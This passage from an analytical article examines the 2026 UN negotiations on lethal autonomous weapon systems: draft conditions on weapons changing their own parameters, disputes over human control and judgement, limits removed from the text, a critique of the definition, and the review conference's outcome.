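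The difference between them matters again in the conditions of use. Under the draft that delegates debated on 1 September, a LAWS may not substantially modify its target or mission parameters unless a person makes or authorises the change. This is close to the French criterion. Turkey's delegate, who cited the matching provision of the final text as paragraph 36(d), said for the record that it allows autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised, including self-protection and navigation.

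As a condition of use, though, the criterion has a different effect. France's Defence Ethics Committee would forbid an army to build or own a weapon able to leave its framework. The draft condition would forbid unauthorised changes to the weapon's parameters, which an army might prevent by switching a function off. The condition would at least avoid the problem of classifying a munition that has the ability but whose crew has orders not to use it. The munition would be a LAWS whatever the orders, and the army would have to make sure that nobody disobeyed them.

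The condition could also be stricter than the French rule. Italy's delegate thought it would restrict systems that keep learning after activation, and the Committee permits such systems within a framework. Its strictness depends largely on the word "substantially". India's delegate asked what separates a substantial change from any other, and New Zealand's delegate wanted "materially" instead, to cover small changes with real effects. If a munition learns in flight to recognise tanks under camouflage netting, competent officials could easily disagree about whether its target parameters have changed substantially.

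Turkey had wanted more freedom for weapons that lose contact under jamming. It proposed that a person could authorise the later use of a system that had modified itself, rather than authorising each modification beforehand. The Chair instead made the condition stricter by removing the words that limited it to weapons "active in an operational context". Germany's delegate agreed that a person should authorise any substantial change, whenever it happens.

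### What France said in the sessions

France accepted the broad definition. On 31 August the French ambassador told the group that its task was to specify how IHL applies to a particular group of weapons. The ambassador was content with "operate together" because it covers complex systems with several components. The ambassador also supported restoring the word "can" to stress capability, and preferred Britain's "circumstances of engagement" to "moment".

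The next day France said that the law requires commanders to reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects, direct them at a specific military objective and limit incidental harm. Commanders must therefore control the autonomous systems they deploy, France said, but the form of control depends on the weapon, its mission and its field of use. Control can be direct or indirect, and people can exercise it when they develop the weapon as well as when they deploy it. The French delegate added that the restrictive measures are "not always all necessary".

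Neither statement mentioned full or partial autonomy. The reasoning behind the French position remained, though, since a commander who sets a framework and then lets the weapon work within it exercises indirect control.

### Control and human judgement

The draft of 1 September listed four main measures for keeping control, which the delegates had discussed in various forms since 2024:

- The chain of command evaluates, on the basis of a legal assessment, the effects of letting the system identify, select and engage targets. It also takes ethical considerations into account.
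- It restricts the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the scale of the operation.
- It ensures that the system does not substantially change its parameters without a person.
- It ensures that people can deactivate or neutralise the system in time.

The adopted report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law, together with measures for exercising them. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, described it this way to the states preparing the conference. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", but he changed the order because some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" before "control". The American delegate argued that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons have for decades used automated controls to carry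 out human judgements. The speed limits in Phalanx's software are an example.

Egypt's delegate feared that an army could then call a system compliant because of its technical controls alone and treat human judgement as an afterthought. Peru's delegate refused any wording that suggested a system could control itself. The two sides were describing different parts of the same process. A speed limit controls the gun, but only a person can judge whether the limit suits a busy strait. The order of the words would matter little if every use of a weapon required that judgement.

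The harder disagreement was over whether a person may make this judgement only once, before launch. Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate wanted to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". Austria also rejected a one-off authorisation, and Switzerland insisted a prior assessment was not enough unless the army also took practical measures to limit the weapon. Germany liked most of the Irish sentence but wanted to cut its last words, which could imply constant oversight.

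France found several parts of the Irish proposal promising, including the idea that commanders act on their judgement of the weapon's effects. Its delegate did not list the words that Germany wanted to cut among those parts. The omission is understandable, because those words would be hard to reconcile with French doctrine, which allows a munition to fly out of contact. Without them, a commander could satisfy the proposed sentence by judging the situation before launch and programming suitable limits into the munition.

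On the last day, Turkey recorded its reading that the final text's references to control and judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Few delegations would dispute the point about constant control. Ireland's proposal contained almost the same statement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accepted it too. But it does not follow that one decision before launch is sufficient, and the states worried about that interpretation had wanted the text to rule it out.

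Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures should be mandatory. Ireland and Egypt wanted them to be. South Korea, Czechia and India regarded them as a list from which an army chooses what suits the situation, and France's statement that not all are always necessary suggests a similar view. India's delegate noted that some weapons cannot be deactivated in time because of their design. If states may choose, an army with a munition it cannot recall could leave out deactivation and rely on a small area and a short flight, which could be adequate over the open sea. But another army could choose whichever measures are least burdensome.

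### What the drafters took out

An earlier version of the text would have confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The drafters removed these limits before the last session, and Stop Killer Robots said it regretted the removal. Without them, an army may set a weapon to target objects that are military only because of how the enemy uses them, such as utility trucks that carry soldiers.

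For the last session the Chair also proposed deleting a limit on the number of engagements a system may carry out by itself. Czechia's delegate welcomed this because a defensive system may have to fire many times within seconds at several simultaneous threats. Germany and South Korea thought that limits on the "scale" of an operation already covered the point. Egypt's delegate replied that the limit was one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could quantify and verify. Both arguments have merit, and a rule could have exempted defences against incoming missiles while keeping a limit for weapons that search for targets on land. If a launcher with fifty munitions had a bad target profile, such a limit could keep it to one wrongful strike instead of dozens.

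The ICRC supported much of the text. Its August working paper called the definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. Its main objections were that the text omitted the limit to military objectives by nature and a ban on weapons that target people. In December 2026, after the review conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit the idea of a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

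Austria's delegate was blunter, saying that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, that the group had deleted important paragraphs, and that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations. Austria still considered it a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Where does a weapon system end?

The international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the definition is as settled as its adoption by consensus suggests. His *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, focuses on the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". The old phrase suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not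 have been part of the weapon system.

The Chair maintained that the new words have the same meaning and are easier to translate. Sari questions whether the meaning is the same, because parts can operate together without depending on each other. In a modern network, one drone may film a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may identify it, and any of several launchers may strike it. In the next attack, different drones, computers and launchers may do these jobs. The combination that makes up the autonomous weapon therefore changes with the circumstances and cannot always be determined in advance.

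The test of capability adds to the difficulty because, read literally, it could cover a sensor or a program that is merely able to contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires for new weapons. Sari does not think such a wide scope is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the GGE intended it.

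Some delegates had good reasons for wanting a loose connection. Pakistan's delegate accepted the new wording on the understanding that it covers systems whose parts are in separate units, and Brazil's welcomed it for much the same reason. Otherwise an army could put the sensor on one drone and the warhead on another, and claim that neither was an autonomous weapon. Australia's delegate, however, said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to a LAWS.

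Target-recommendation software shows the problem most clearly. As long as an officer must approve each target, a person intervenes, and the software and launchers together are not autonomous. But if the army can connect the software directly to the launchers by changing a setting, the combination is arguably already *capable* of working without the officer. One official might then classify the whole network as a LAWS, while another might wait until someone changes the setting. The new definition works well for a single munition or gun, but less well for the networks some armies are now building.

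### The review conference

The GGE recommended that states at the CCW's seventh review conference consider and endorse its elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The main dispute was over whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Halfway through the conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026),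 which summarises a report in The Guardian. France had called for a binding protocol since 2024 but was not one of the seven.

In September, while the states were preparing the conference, Russia's delegate had welcomed the GGE's report and said the group should continue. But Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought each state should choose its own methods of control. Turkey had said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Britain and China avoided the question. Britain's delegate wanted a mandate that could "command broad support", and China's wanted a mutually acceptable one. The United States, like Russia, opposed new binding rules and argued that existing law was enough.

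The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. Every party had to agree, so the majority could not impose a negotiating mandate. The Guardian attributes the failure to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also cites American opposition.

The new mandate asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on these weapons. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that states will keep drafting until 2028 and that the expert group will recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Journalists described this outcome in opposite ways. Bot Mutiny's headline reports that the talks collapsed, whereas *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, reports that countries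 agreed to open a path to an international agreement.

Both descriptions are defensible. The old mandate covered only *elements* of an instrument, and states have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. But they have not agreed to make it binding or to adopt it when the drafting ends, and any party can still block it. Paragraph 25 is explicitly a working definition, so the drafters could still narrow it, close the gap over timing, or bring back a separate class of fully autonomous weapons.
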